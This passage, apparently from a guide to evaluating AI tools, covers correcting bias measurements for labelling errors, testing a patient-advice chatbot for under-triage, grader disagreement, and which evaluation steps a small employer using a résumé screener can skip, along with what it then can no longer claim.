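The measured ratio is 0.83, so a screener that fails the four-fifths rule appears to pass. The employer can correct the gap by dividing it by 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7, which turns the measured 4.9 points back into 7. This works only if labelling errors are unrelated to selection. For example, if the method mislabels mainly the group B applicants most likely to be selected, the corrected figure will also be wrong.

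### What changes for a medical adviser

For a chatbot that advises patients, the main outcome should be dangerous under-triage, counted separately from unnecessary referrals. A one-sided margin is usually enough, because the hospital only has to show that the chatbot is not much worse than its current service. Clinicians should decide beforehand which cases justify different advice for different groups.

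Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend reporting how results change with the patient's wording, the answer format and the method of grading. In their own checks, a physician who had not seen the models' answers reviewed 60 cases that a language model had rewritten in patients' language, and found that eight had changed in urgency or content. The two models used as judges agreed on only 13 of 24 answers, many of them chosen because they were difficult. For 15 disputed answers, the researchers asked the physician separately what the model had recommended and what it should have recommended. Most of the disagreement was about the correct level of care, so a hospital should ask its graders both questions.

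The test should also let the chatbot ask questions and include real people describing symptoms in their own words. During the hidden trial run, patients would get advice only from the existing service. A randomised rollout would need ethical review, a way to reach patients who may have received dangerous advice, and a predefined rule for stopping early.

### Costs, and what a small deployer can leave out

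The International Network advises evaluators to weigh statistical power against their budget, but gives no prices. It leaves open whether cheaper versions of a test are good practice. Running the model is probably a small part of the cost. Four comparisons, each with 7,400 pairs, take about 60,000 requests, which would cost about $360 at an illustrative 2,000 tokens (pieces of words) per request and $3 per million tokens. If two people each spend five minutes per application on the 600 in dispute, the review takes 100 hours.

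A small employer can still write down its claim, set its margin and record the model version, because these steps take little time. If it skips other steps, it can conclude less from the test.

| Step left out | Claim the employer can no longer make |
|---|---|
| Résumés built from its own jobs | The screener recognises qualified applicants for those jobs |
| All but 500 of the paired profiles | The name gap is below one point (500 pairs can usually support only about three) |
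| Tests in other formats | The result would survive a change of wording or answer format |
| Hidden trial run | The test results carry over to real applications |
| Randomised rollout | Hiring is better or fairer with the screener than without it |
| Reading a sample of rejected files | The screener in use rarely rejects qualified people |

The choice of statistical test also matters more when samples are small. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* found that the test has considerably less power with a continuity correction, which Gao and colleagues used, than without one. The difference is slight with thousands of pairs, but an employer with a few hundred should use the uncorrected test.

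An employer that can't afford to test for wrongful rejections can still use the screener to decide which résumés its recruiters read first, as long as they read every résumé before choosing whom to interview.
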